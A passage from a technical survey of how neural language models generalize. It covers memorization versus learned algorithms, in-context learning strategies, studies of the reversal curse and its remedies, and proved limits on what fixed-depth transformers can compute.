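A model meets a behavioural criterion for having learned an algorithm if it gives correct outputs over a stated domain. The domain matters because a complete lookup table of 12,769 entries meets this criterion for addition modulo 113, but no finite table can meet it for addition of whole numbers. A model meets an internal criterion if researchers can find the steps of a procedure inside the network and correctly predict from that procedure how altering a step will change the output. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network meets both criteria.

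The two criteria give different results for the model that Chang and colleagues trained on the two-path task, where the role (teacher or founder) both helps identify Petra Solm and affects the answer. The model eventually reached 96% accuracy, which nearly passes the behavioural test, but it had a separate internal state for Petra Solm in each role rather than a single one.

Interventions showed the same thing. In the ordinary two-hop task, the answer depended mainly on the positions where the model had formed a shared representation of the person. With two paths, it depended strongly on the representations of both the first and second tokens, and there was no single point where replacing Petra Solm with someone else would change the answers to all questions about her. The model does compute its answers somehow, so the internal criterion can be applied only after specifying which procedure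 to look for. Here, the model does not meet the criterion for the two-step procedure that defines the task.

The opposite disagreement occurs during grokking. A test of outputs alone would have found no algorithm in Nanda and colleagues' network while one was gradually forming.

### Why the distinction might collapse

Infinitely many functions fit any finite dataset. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Nanda and colleagues' networks, for example, generalized from the same data only with weight decay or a similar constraint. Generalization therefore depends on both the data and the learner.

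A second argument is that the same computation inside a trained network can be both interpolation and the use of an algorithm. Suppose the network recognizes an unseen red square using an additive representation of colour and shape, like those Uselis and colleagues studied. It is interpolating, because it builds the result out of familiar examples. It is also executing a rule, which is to read the colour, read the shape and combine them.

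Chang and colleagues' ordinary two-hop model can also be described in both ways. Interventions confirmed that its answers depend on the similar representations it gives to fragments that refer to the same person. Treating those fragments as interchangeable is substitution, but mapping a fragment to a person, and then that person and the final token to an answer, is the two-step algorithm.

Neighbour interpolation raises the same issue. If a network places 40 + 50 next to 30 + 60 in its representation, copying the answer from the nearest training example will work, but only because the network has already done most of the addition. An explanation therefore has to account for the representation as well as the copying.

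These arguments succeed for inputs that both descriptions cover, but they don't show that a model which handles those inputs by substitution will also handle other inputs.

### Commutativity as a test case

Chang and colleagues divide generalization into three mechanisms. The first is functional equivalence, or substitution. The second uses general properties of a function, such as commutativity (the order of the inputs doesn't matter) or the irrelevance of one input. The third is shared operators, or reusing the same computation at different positions.

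Addition modulo 113 shows how commutativity falls between substitution and a full algorithm. Suppose a model has memorized a random 30% of all ordered pairs, including 5 + 9 but not 9 + 5. Substitution can't provide the missing answer, since no two numbers are interchangeable. A model that knows that order is irrelevant can simply look up 5 + 9. About 30% of the unseen pairs have their mirror image in the training set, so simple arithmetic gives the following expected scores:

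| What the model uses | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| Memorized pairs and substitution | About 1% (chance) |
| Memorized pairs and commutativity | About 30% |
| A general procedure for addition | About 100% |

The accounts also predict which pairs the model will get right. A model that relies on commutativity should succeed on pairs whose reverse was in the training data and fail on the others.

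The training data contains evidence for commutativity, since about 570 pairs of different numbers appear in both orders, always with matching answers. Chang and colleagues' definition of coverage excludes this evidence when the question is 9 + 5, because it counts support separately for each fragment. A learner that pools evidence across all numbers can use it. A network can also have commutativity built in if it adds the representations of the two numbers before doing anything else. It then can't distinguish their order, so it doesn't need evidence that order is irrelevant.

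The 30% score would count as coverage if substitution were defined to include swapping the order of the inputs. But a definition that included every useful property of addition would amount to the rule for addition, and would no longer describe what the data alone supports.

A model can also generalize by reusing an operation it has learned. A model that can add any two numbers could add three by applying the same operation to the first sum and the remaining number, without seeing three-number examples. An ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer, so an operation learned in one layer isn't automatically available in another. Chang and colleagues point to recurrent networks and transformers that share weights across layers as designs that make reuse easier.

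They call their taxonomy preliminary. Their random tables exclude the last two mechanisms, so they have not measured how often models use those two, and real tasks usually allow all three. Still, the taxonomy turns a vague dispute into predictions about particular inputs.

Intervening on internal states can distinguish models even when their outputs match. If a network has a single internal state for Petra Solm, replacing it should change the answer for every description of her. If it has a separate state for each role, replacing one should affect only the descriptions that use that role. Nikankin and colleagues' results on arithmetic fall in between, because switching off one heuristic did the most damage to the problems it applied to but also affected others.

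### Memorized tasks or a rule for new ones

In-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights, allows a more quantitative test. For some tasks, researchers can calculate exactly what a memorizing model and a rule-following model should each output.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt shows up to 16 inputs x with their outputs, where

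y = w · x + noise

and the model predicts each output from the examples before it. Training used a fixed list of M tasks but unlimited fresh examples of each one, so the researchers could vary the diversity of tasks separately from the amount of data.

The best strategy for the training tasks is to memorize them. A memorizing estimator compares the prompt with every w on the list and averages them, giving each one a weight proportional to

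exp(−(sum of squared errors on the prompt) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Its estimate always lies inside the convex hull of the training tasks. The best strategy for new tasks drawn at random is ridge regression, which calculates w from the prompt:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs in the prompt, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The formula does not use the training tasks.

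With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing estimator and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training on more examples of the same tasks reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Over a range of task counts just below the threshold, more examples moved the model away from ridge regression. Above it, they moved the model closer, and it solved new tasks almost optimally, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

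Two further results make it hard to describe the successful models as interpolating between remembered tasks. On new tasks about midway between two training tasks, a model trained on 32,768 tasks matched ridge regression, while the memorizing estimator did worse. The model also did better on new tasks than a blurred version of that estimator, which treats each remembered task as a range of similar tasks. Imprecise memory of the training tasks therefore doesn't explain the model's success.

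The threshold also rose only slowly with the number of dimensions, from about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁵ in 16 and 2¹⁶ in 32. A model that relied on nearby training tasks would need exponentially more of them as dimensions increased. This is strong evidence, by the behavioural criterion, that the model learned a general rule. Raventós and colleagues compared outputs and did not look for the steps of ridge regression inside the network.

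### Predicting which strategy wins

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to predict when a model will use each strategy. They studied a regression task, a classification task and a simpler task in which the model sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. The urn comes from a fixed list of training urns.

Suppose there are eight colours and four of the first ten balls are red. The generalizing strategy adds one to each colour's count, which gives red a probability of (4 + 1) / (10 + 8), or 28%. Now suppose the model was trained on only two urns, one with 10% red balls and one with 50%, with the other colours equally common within each. Under the memorizing strategy, the balls probably came from the second urn, and the probability of red is about 48%. Memorizing is better if the urn is one of those two, but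 may be much worse if it is new.

Wurgaft and colleagues treat a model's prediction as a mixture of the two strategies. The weight on memorizing is 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2

N is the amount of training. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing strategies on the training tasks, so the first term measures how much better memorizing fits the data. K_G and K_M are the complexities of the two strategies, which the researchers estimated by compressing each strategy's code and data. The memorizing strategy becomes more complex as tasks are added because it has to list them all. The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the models' outputs.

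Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the general rule. As evidence accumulates, the memorizing strategy's better fit can outweigh its complexity, so a model may generalize at first and later stop. In grokking, by contrast, the model memorizes first and generalizes later. One difference is that a correct rule for modular addition fits the training data perfectly, whereas a model that has memorized the training urns can predict their balls better than one that only counts.

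With three parameters fitted to each group of 11 training runs, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression models' predictions and agreed with 92% of the classification models' answers. It also predicted that the time before a model switches to memorizing would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and measured times on the urn task mostly followed the predicted curve.

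The method considers only two strategies, and the researchers fitted it to sequences from the training tasks, not to new ones. The size of a strategy's compressed code is also a crude measure of how complex the strategy is for a transformer. In three of the classification settings, the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing strategy's code by five to make the formula fit.

The two groups disagree about what longer training does above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues held that it only brings a model closer to the general rule, and quadrupling the training time of their small models did not move the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found that models with many training tasks moved closer to both strategies, but faster towards memorizing, and suspect that these models would eventually memorize too. Finite training runs can't settle this, and Wurgaft and colleagues accept that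 the switch to memorizing might take practically forever when there are enough tasks for the two strategies to give similar outputs.

### Where the accounts compete

The coverage and algorithm accounts describe the same process at two levels when they explain why a model adopts a strategy. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the number of training tasks affects both how much memorizing improves the fit and how complex the memorized solution is. The learner's preference for simple solutions determines how much that complexity counts against it. Broad coverage leads the model to learn a rule, which it then uses to handle new tasks.

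The accounts compete over what a particular model will do with an input that can't be formed by substitution. A general rule can explain near-optimal regression on new tasks, but the strong version of the coverage account can't, because it relies on memory of the test items.

The two explanations also disagree about model size, and the in-context experiments count against the algorithm account. Wurgaft and colleagues' models memorized more with wider feed-forward networks, and the fitted penalty on complexity shrank. Raventós and colleagues' small transformer needed more diverse tasks to generalize when they made it wider or deeper, although widening their standard model had no effect. Huang and colleagues found the reverse with modular addition, probably because their smaller models could hardly retain a rare task alongside web text. Even small in-context models could use a general rule,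 so extra capacity mainly made memorizing easier.

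## Why do models fail to recall facts in reverse?

The reversal curse is the clearest case of a gap that did not shrink as models grew. According to the limit account, it persists because models store facts in only one direction. Researchers have tested whether the transformer itself imposes this limit by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the training text or objective.

### Invented celebrities and real parents

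Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on short statements about made-up people. For 30 facts, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. A third set of 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible. The researchers wrote each fact in 30 ways for each order.

When a question followed the training order, the 175-billion-parameter model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50% of the time. Descriptions scored lower partly because the model had to match their exact wording. When a question reversed that order, accuracy was 0.0% for names and 0.1% for descriptions.

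A score of zero could hide partial learning, so the researchers also checked whether the models gave the correct name a higher probability than a random one. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, three at each of four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Making the dataset more than ten times larger didn't help either.

The same researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity in only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The true drop is larger than the difference between 79% and 33%, because the reverse test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent.

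This second test is weaker evidence about the cause because nobody outside OpenAI could check how often GPT-4's training text named the parent before the child. GPT-4 might also have learned to avoid identifying private individuals, although Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

### What next-token training changes

A left-to-right model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its parts:

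P("A is B") = P(A) × P(is | A) × P(B | A is)

Training on "A is B" raises all three factors, but only the last connects the two entities, and it predicts B from A. The reverse question depends on P(A | B is), which doesn't appear in the product. The rules of probability don't tie it to those factors either, because "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, and a model can assign a high probability to one and a low probability to the other without contradiction.

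Training on one order therefore provides no direct signal for the other. It could still have an indirect effect, since the same weights produce both answers. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, calculated whether it does in simplified models. The simplest reads one token x and gives each possible next token y the score

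s(y | x) = xᵀΘy

where x and y are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and Θ is a table of weights. If each token has its own coordinate, this score is just the entry of Θ in row x and column y. One training step on "x, then y" changes the table as follows, where η is the learning rate and p is the model's current probability:

- The entry in row x, column y rises by η(1 − p(y | x)).
- The entry in row x, column v falls by η p(v | x), for every other token v.

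All these changes are in row x. The reverse question uses the entry in row y, column x, which they leave unchanged. Adding rows and columns would not alter this, so a larger model of this kind does no better.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions. The probability of the trained continuation approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse never rises above 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The result holds even if the training data contains many other pairs in both orders.

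They also trained a 24-layer model in the style of GPT-2, using a single token for each entity. The training data had 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order only. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but when tested on the 60 pairs in the order it hadn't seen, it did no better than picking a token at random.

The proof explains why training on a fact's forward statement doesn't help a model recall the reverse. It is less informative about whether a model could learn a general rule from other reversible pairs, because under its assumptions one pair can hardly affect another. The experiment allowed such learning in principle, but 140 pairs may be too few for a model to learn the rule.

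### Changing the text

The simplest remedy is to train on the missing order as well. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, without reversing chosen segments such as names. These models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. They argue that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text don't remove the problem, because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are rare. A rare fact may therefore appear in only one order.

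A model might also fail because it doesn't know that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this possibility from the effect of word order. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on paragraphs about invented people. Suppose the text states "A is the father of B" and never gives the inverse. Two questions are then possible:

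| Question | Needs the inverse relation? | Direction of recall |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of A? | Yes | A to B, as in training |
| Who is the father of B? | No | B to A |

Under good training conditions, the models correctly answered over 95% of questions like the first, so they had learned the inverse relation. Accuracy was far lower, though not always zero, when they had to recall A from B, and it reached about 50% on one set of reversed questions. The researchers shuffled the sentences within each paragraph, so some paragraphs may have mentioned B before A.

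The training text stated people's jobs in both orders, as in "A's job is chef" and "chef is the job of A", and accuracy on these facts was nearly the same in both directions. Zhu, Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal failures on other facts to left-to-right decoding, but the models also decoded from left to right when answering about jobs. The order of the training text better fits both the failures and the job results.

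### Changing the objective

Early evidence that the training objective matters came from comparing models. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on reversed facts, while Llama scored 0%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the better evidence is that a modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.

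Coda-Forno and colleagues compared three training objectives more closely. The first was ordinary next-token prediction, and the second was masked language modelling, in which the model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. In the third, a left-to-right model read a copy of each sentence with some words hidden, then had to predict the complete sentence. If the copy hid A, the model read B before it had to produce A.

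In the simplest dataset, each fact consisted of three tokens: an entity, a relation and another entity. Nearly all the facts appeared in both orders, but the researchers withheld the reverse of 200 facts for testing. Next-token prediction scored close to zero on these and on the other datasets. The two masking methods did much better:

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right model with masked copies | Either method, first entity never hidden |
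|---|---|---|---|
| Simple three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Berglund and colleagues' fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The two masking methods in the lower rows are hard to compare because the researchers used BERT-Large for one and the newer, larger Gemma 3 4B for the other. The more informative last column shows that the models failed every reversed question when the first entity always remained visible. They could condition on the first entity or copy it, but never had to work it out from the second entity.

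The same thing happened in the forward direction. A masked model that saw B in context thousands of times during training, but never had to restore it, still scored 0% when asked to complete "A is".

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that a successful model stores a fact once and reads it in both directions. They compared the activity of the feed-forward networks when the model was about to answer "A is" and "B is", and found that the two patterns were far apart. Given the difference between two patterns, a linear classifier also could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two different facts. For the left-to-right model, the classifier could not separate reversed facts even from completely unrelated ones.

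These results suggest, but don't prove, that the models store the two directions separately. The two prompts require different answers, so we would expect some difference in activity even if both directions shared storage. The researchers also acknowledge that a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link. However, the models had not merely learned that A and B belong together, because they never produced A when given B in a sentence where A would be the wrong answer.

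### Why filling one gap helps with another

Masked diffusion models, which generate text by gradually filling in hidden tokens, are less prone to the reversal curse, but hiding tokens at random during training doesn't fully explain why. Hiding A in "A is B" trains a model to fill a gap before B, while the reversed question, "B is …", has the gap after B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains how learning can transfer between these two positions.

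In a one-layer model, a visible token B at position j adds the following amount to the score for A at the hidden position i:

αᵢⱼ × Y(A, B)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, and Y(A, B) is how strongly B counts as evidence for A. Training on the gap before B raises Y(A, B). If position affects only the attention weights, the gap after B can use the same stored value, as long as its attention weight on B is large enough.

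The theory therefore predicts that the method of encoding positions should matter. Absolute encodings add position information to the token's content, so the evidence B provides can depend on where it stands. RoPE and ALiBi, two relative encodings, change only the attention scores. RoPE does this by rotating lists of numbers according to distance, and ALiBi by adding a term for distance. The researchers trained one-layer models on pairs of matching letters, always in the same order, and then tested the opposite order:

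| Position encoding | Reverse accuracy, 10 positions | Reverse accuracy, 20 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| RoPE | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| ALiBi | 99.8% | 99.5% |

All the models scored above 97% in the training order. A one-layer left-to-right model also learned that order, but scored 0% on the reverse. So a small change in architecture could determine whether learning transferred to the reverse order, even when the text and the objective stayed the same.

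Results from real diffusion models are less clear-cut. Further training the large diffusion model LLaDA on parent-child pairs in one order made the correct answers to reversed questions more probable, but still less probable than in the forward direction. The theory covers only one layer, and it doesn't explain how a model learns that two relations are inverses.

The theory is compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' evidence for separate entries. The model uses the number Y(A, B) to find A from B, whether the gap comes before or after B, and a different number, Y(B, A), to find B from A. Random hiding trains both numbers, so a masked model could answer in both directions without storing the fact as a single reversible entry.

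### Is the problem one of binding?

None of this explains why a left-to-right model doesn't learn to reverse new facts after seeing thousands of reversible ones. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) argue that transformers fail to bind different representations of an entity into one concept.

The first experiment used no names. Each entity had a single learnable embedding (a list of numbers representing it), and standard transformers had to predict one entity from another entity and a relation. For some entities, training included only one direction of each fact. The models still ranked the correct answers to the reversed questions highly. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.98.

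A short calculation shows how this is possible. Let a and b be the embeddings of two entities, and let the tables R and S represent a relation and its inverse. A simple model could score the two directions as

- b given a: bᵀRa
- a given b: aᵀSb

If S is R with its rows and columns exchanged, the two scores are always equal. A model that learned this from other pairs would be able to recall the reverse of every fact it learned without training on the reverse, as long as it used the same embedding for an entity in the question and in the answer. Wang and Sun did not show that their networks use this method.

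The result is surprising because Zhu, Huang and colleagues' model also had one token per entity, and it failed. Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities for learning the rule, rather than 140 pairs, and trained for 3 million steps. They also reported the best test score from any point in training, which somewhat overstates how well the model would do in practice. The amount of data may not fully explain the difference, since next-token prediction also failed on Coda-Forno and colleagues' single-token facts, which involved 1,000 entities and 20 relations.

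Wang and Sun next gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Standard transformers now scored 0.0% on reversed questions at every depth the researchers tried. One of the two reasons they suggest is what they call inconsistency. A model may represent Orla Venn differently when it reads her name in the lower layers and when it prepares to write it in the upper ones, so what it learns about one representation doesn't carry over to the other.

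The other suggested reason is entanglement, or interference between entities with overlapping names. Suppose two entities in the same training batch activate a feed-forward layer with strengths α and β, and the training signal would ideally move their representations in directions g and h. One step actually moves the first representation by

η(α·α)g + η(α·β)h

The second term is unwanted. It grows with the overlap between α and β, so learning about Orla Venn also changes what the model represents about Orla Lantry.

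To test these ideas, the researchers built a model that predicts the internal representation of the answer instead of its name. The model compares its prediction with the representation it forms when reading the answer, which encourages consistency between the two. It learned to reverse facts to a substantial degree, even though its training text did not state the tested facts in reverse. It did worse with more layers or more shared names, as the entanglement idea predicts. Widening it helped a little, and adding a memory layer that kept entities separate helped much more. But the memory layer did not help an ordinary transformer, so separating the entities was not enough without consistency.

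This is good evidence that consistent representations can make reversal learnable, at least in artificial data. The remedy depends on knowing where the model forms its concepts. The memory layer effectively gives each name its own embedding, which would be a disadvantage if one person had two names. The experiments don't show that GPT-3 failed for the same reasons. The binding and next-token training explanations are compatible, because poor binding could explain why a model doesn't make up for the missing training signal.

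### Facts in the prompt

Models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt. If the prompt contains "A is B", attention can copy information about A into the model's representation of B, and the model can use it to answer a later question about B. It doesn't need a link from B to A stored in its weights. Coda-Forno and colleagues cite two 2025 papers by Lampinen and colleagues on the broader difference between using information in the prompt and using information in the weights.

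This ability also has to be learned. Zhu, Liu and colleagues gave their models prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", with new names. Models trained on 2,000 sets of invented relationships almost always failed, while those trained on 10,000 sets were right at least 95% of the time. However, the prompt includes only two people, so a model can succeed by naming the one who wasn't just mentioned. As the researchers point out, this doesn't require a deep understanding of the relation.

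### Reverse recall in recent models

Recent commercial models have a much smaller gap on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Its direct questions ask for the entity that comes later in the Wikipedia passage, and its reverse questions ask for the earlier one. The study counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply the later entity when given the original passage up to where that entity appears.

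Without writing any reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 gained about 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, so the gap fell from 9 points to 2.

When the questions were multiple choice, nine models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

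That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options. A model can start from Oasis, recall the Boardwalk in the usual direction, and match it to the question. Recognizing the answer therefore doesn't require an entry that leads from the club to the band. Reasoning may help in the same way, by letting the model propose several bands and check each one. The test for encoding doesn't establish the conclusion either, because it also requires the model to produce the entities in their original order.

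### Has the gap closed because models saw both orders?

The gap was 46 points for GPT-4 on the celebrity test and 9 points for GPT-5 on Calderon and colleagues' test, but these scores don't establish that the gap shrank, because the tests differed. The celebrity questions were about parents who may be known only through their children, while Calderon and colleagues chose facts from an encyclopedia and filtered out ambiguous questions. The tests also counted success differently.

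Exposure to both orders is still a likely reason for the small gap. Facts on Wikipedia often appear on other pages too, some of which will mention the entities in the opposite order. Berglund and colleagues predicted in 2023 that large and varied training sets could hide the reversal curse in this way. Zhu, Liu and colleagues showed with job facts that exposure to both orders can be enough, without changing the model or its objective.

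Experiments that control the order in which facts are stated give stronger evidence. Coda-Forno and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction to train Gemma 3 4B, a model released in 2025, on new facts stated in only one direction. It still scored near zero when tested in reverse. But Gemma 3 4B is small, and the largest controlled test appears to be Berglund and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3, so today's largest models may have a more general ability to reverse facts.

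If exposure causes the gap, the gap should be widest for facts that are rarely written in reverse. Calderon and colleagues found that rare facts are harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from little-read ones. But this comparison sorts facts by how well known they are, not by how often each order appears in text, which outsiders can't count.

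### How far the limit is architectural

A left-to-right transformer can learn to store a fact in both directions, without any change to its architecture, when it is trained on reversed text or masked copies. The strongest version of the limit account is therefore wrong about reversal. The model stores a fact in one direction when it is trained with next-token prediction on text that states the fact in a single order. Adding parameters under those conditions has not helped, and adding text in the other order closes the gap only for the facts that text states.

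Architecture matters more for whether a model that has learned a fact in one direction can infer the reverse. The choice of position encoding affected how well masked models did this, and Wang and Sun's design let a model that predicts answers from left to right do it. Ordinary language models seem unable to do this for facts stored in their weights, and the results so far don't show whether more data and longer training could change that without a new design.

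## What can a network of fixed depth not compute?

According to the limit account, networks fail on reversed facts because they store facts in one direction, and they fail on tasks with several steps because their depth is fixed. Some limits of fixed depth have been proved mathematically, so more training data can't remove them. But most of these proofs concern very long inputs and imply much less about short questions.

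### The steps in one forward pass

A transformer with 32 layers runs the same 32 layers whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000. A longer prompt gives each layer more positions to process, but the layer processes them in parallel.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the serial steps more exactly. They break the computation into simple operations on at most two numbers, such as one addition, and find the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the two pairs can be added at the same time, and adding T numbers takes about log₂ T steps. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the longest chain on an input of T tokens has at most

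11,322 + 20 log₂ T

steps. Doubling the input adds only 20 steps, because attention has to sum over more tokens. At the maximum input length, the total is 11,662, compared with 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version. The larger model therefore has 27 times the parameters but only 2.6 times the serial depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives a bound of 21,235 for a newer model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, although it comes from an automatic tool that is less precise than a calculation by hand. All these figures are upper bounds, and they count elementary arithmetic rather than steps of reasoning.

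### Circuits of constant depth

Theorists study bounded depth using circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 if the count reaches a set number. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve at a fixed depth, with the number of gates growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. The class includes multiplying two long numbers.

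Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC0. Each attention layer computes weighted averages, which threshold circuits can do at constant depth, so a fixed number of layers also needs only constant depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that this remains true even if the transformer's width grows as a fixed power of the input length n. A fixed-depth transformer could leave TC0 only if its width grew faster than any fixed power of n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) explains that extra width only provides more space for intermediate values.

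Two important problems probably lie outside TC0. One is recognizing regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading from left to right. A hard example is tracking the order of five cups while someone keeps swapping them. The other is graph connectivity, which means deciding whether a path leads from one point in a graph to another.

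Nobody has proved that either problem is outside TC0. For regular languages, the claim depends on the assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. For connectivity, it depends on the assumption that TC0 doesn't contain every problem a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n. Most complexity theorists believe both assumptions, but if they are false, a fixed-depth transformer might be able to solve these problems at any length.

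A later paper, *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), proves without any such assumption that a left-to-right transformer with L layers can't apply L functions from the prompt in sequence unless its width grows as some power of the input length. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier. This theorem also concerns growing inputs, so it doesn't imply that a wide two-layer model must fail on a short two-step problem.

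### How far a little more depth goes

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that both problems become solvable if depth grows in proportion to log n. In the cups example, a model can combine consecutive swaps in pairs, then combine the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on, so eight swaps take three rounds and a thousand take ten. The intermediate results never get bigger, because five cups have only 120 possible orders.

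The proof uses a looped transformer, which repeats the same block of layers. For an ordinary transformer, the researchers show that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognize a regular language in strings of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up. A similar formula covers connectivity. Their general bounds guarantee the following sizes:

| Layers | Regular languages: length of string | Connectivity: points in the graph |
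|---|---|---|
| 32 | About 54 | 64 |
| 80 | About 220,000 | About 1 billion |

The paper's introduction gives limits about twice as large. Both sets of limits are sizes at which suitable weights are guaranteed to exist, and a model might also succeed on larger inputs. The connectivity figures are less practical than they look, because the construction needs n² tokens to describe the graph and another n³ blank tokens as working space. A graph with a billion points would take about 10²⁷ tokens, so prompt length would limit the model long before depth did.

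Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on a version of the cups problem, using sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements. For each model shape, they recorded the longest sequence on which the best model was at least 95% accurate. Doubling this length took about five more layers, whereas doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven rearrangements. Their fitted curves give a length of about 23 rearrangements for a six-layer model of width 512. Quadrupling its depth or doubling its width would roughly quadruple the parameters, but on the same curves the deeper model reaches about 310 rearrangements and the wider one only 30. The theorems were therefore a good guide to what training achieved on this task.

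### Following links by doubling

A similar shortcut, called pointer doubling, helps with chains of facts in the prompt. Suppose the prompt lists eight links, from A to B, from B to C, and so on up to I. Every entry can look up another entry at the same time:

| Stage | A points to | B points to | E points to | Links covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | C | F | 1 |
| Round 1 | C | D | G | 2 |
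| Round 2 | E | F | I | 4 |
| Round 3 | I | (chain ends) | (chain ends) | 8 |

In the third round, A already points to E, and E already points to I, so one lookup covers the last four links.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, prove that a transformer can follow k links in this way with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. Each added layer roughly doubles the number of links the model can follow, so ten layers are enough for 511 links. In their task, a model takes the last letter of a string, finds where that letter previously occurred, reads the letter that followed it, and repeats from there. Each step leads to earlier text, which suits a model that reads from left to right.

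Small transformers learned to do this. Models with four layers handled up to four links, those with five handled eight, and those with six handled 16, the most the researchers tried. The attention patterns closely matched the pointers in the proof. The doubling depends on attention updating every position in parallel. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time into a running memory, need either at least k layers or a width that grows with input length.

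Sanford and colleagues also argue that a transformer of moderate width can't do much better than doubling. Their argument relies on another unproven assumption, the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. Suppose many computers with limited memory have to decide whether N points form one ring or two rings of half the size. The conjecture is that the number of rounds of communication they need grows in proportion to log N.

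### Does doubling work for stored facts?

Pointer doubling works because each link has its own position in the prompt. But when a model has to answer from memory where Ivo Lantry's teacher comes from, the prompt contains no entry for his teacher, Petra Solm. The model must retrieve her before it can look up her home town.

In principle, the model could first combine "teacher" and "home town" into a single function, as it would combine two swaps of the cups, and then apply that function to Lantry. But the combined function can be very large. Storing the order of five cups takes only 7 bits, while storing an arbitrary answer for each of a million people takes about 20 million. In a model of width 4,096, at 16 bits per number, one token's activations hold about 65,000 bits. Yao and colleagues' lower bound on depth rests on a comparison of this kind. In their questions, the relations come before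 the person's name, so whatever the model computes about the combined relation has to fit into a limited number of activations. Real relations are less arbitrary than a random table and may compress better.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs that answer k-hop questions from memory in a single pass. Both use k layers. In the first, each layer contains a complete table of facts and looks up one hop. In the second, each person's representation includes the answer to every chain of k relations, and the layers only select the right one. With 20 relations, each representation in the second design must include 400 answers for two hops and 160,000 for four.

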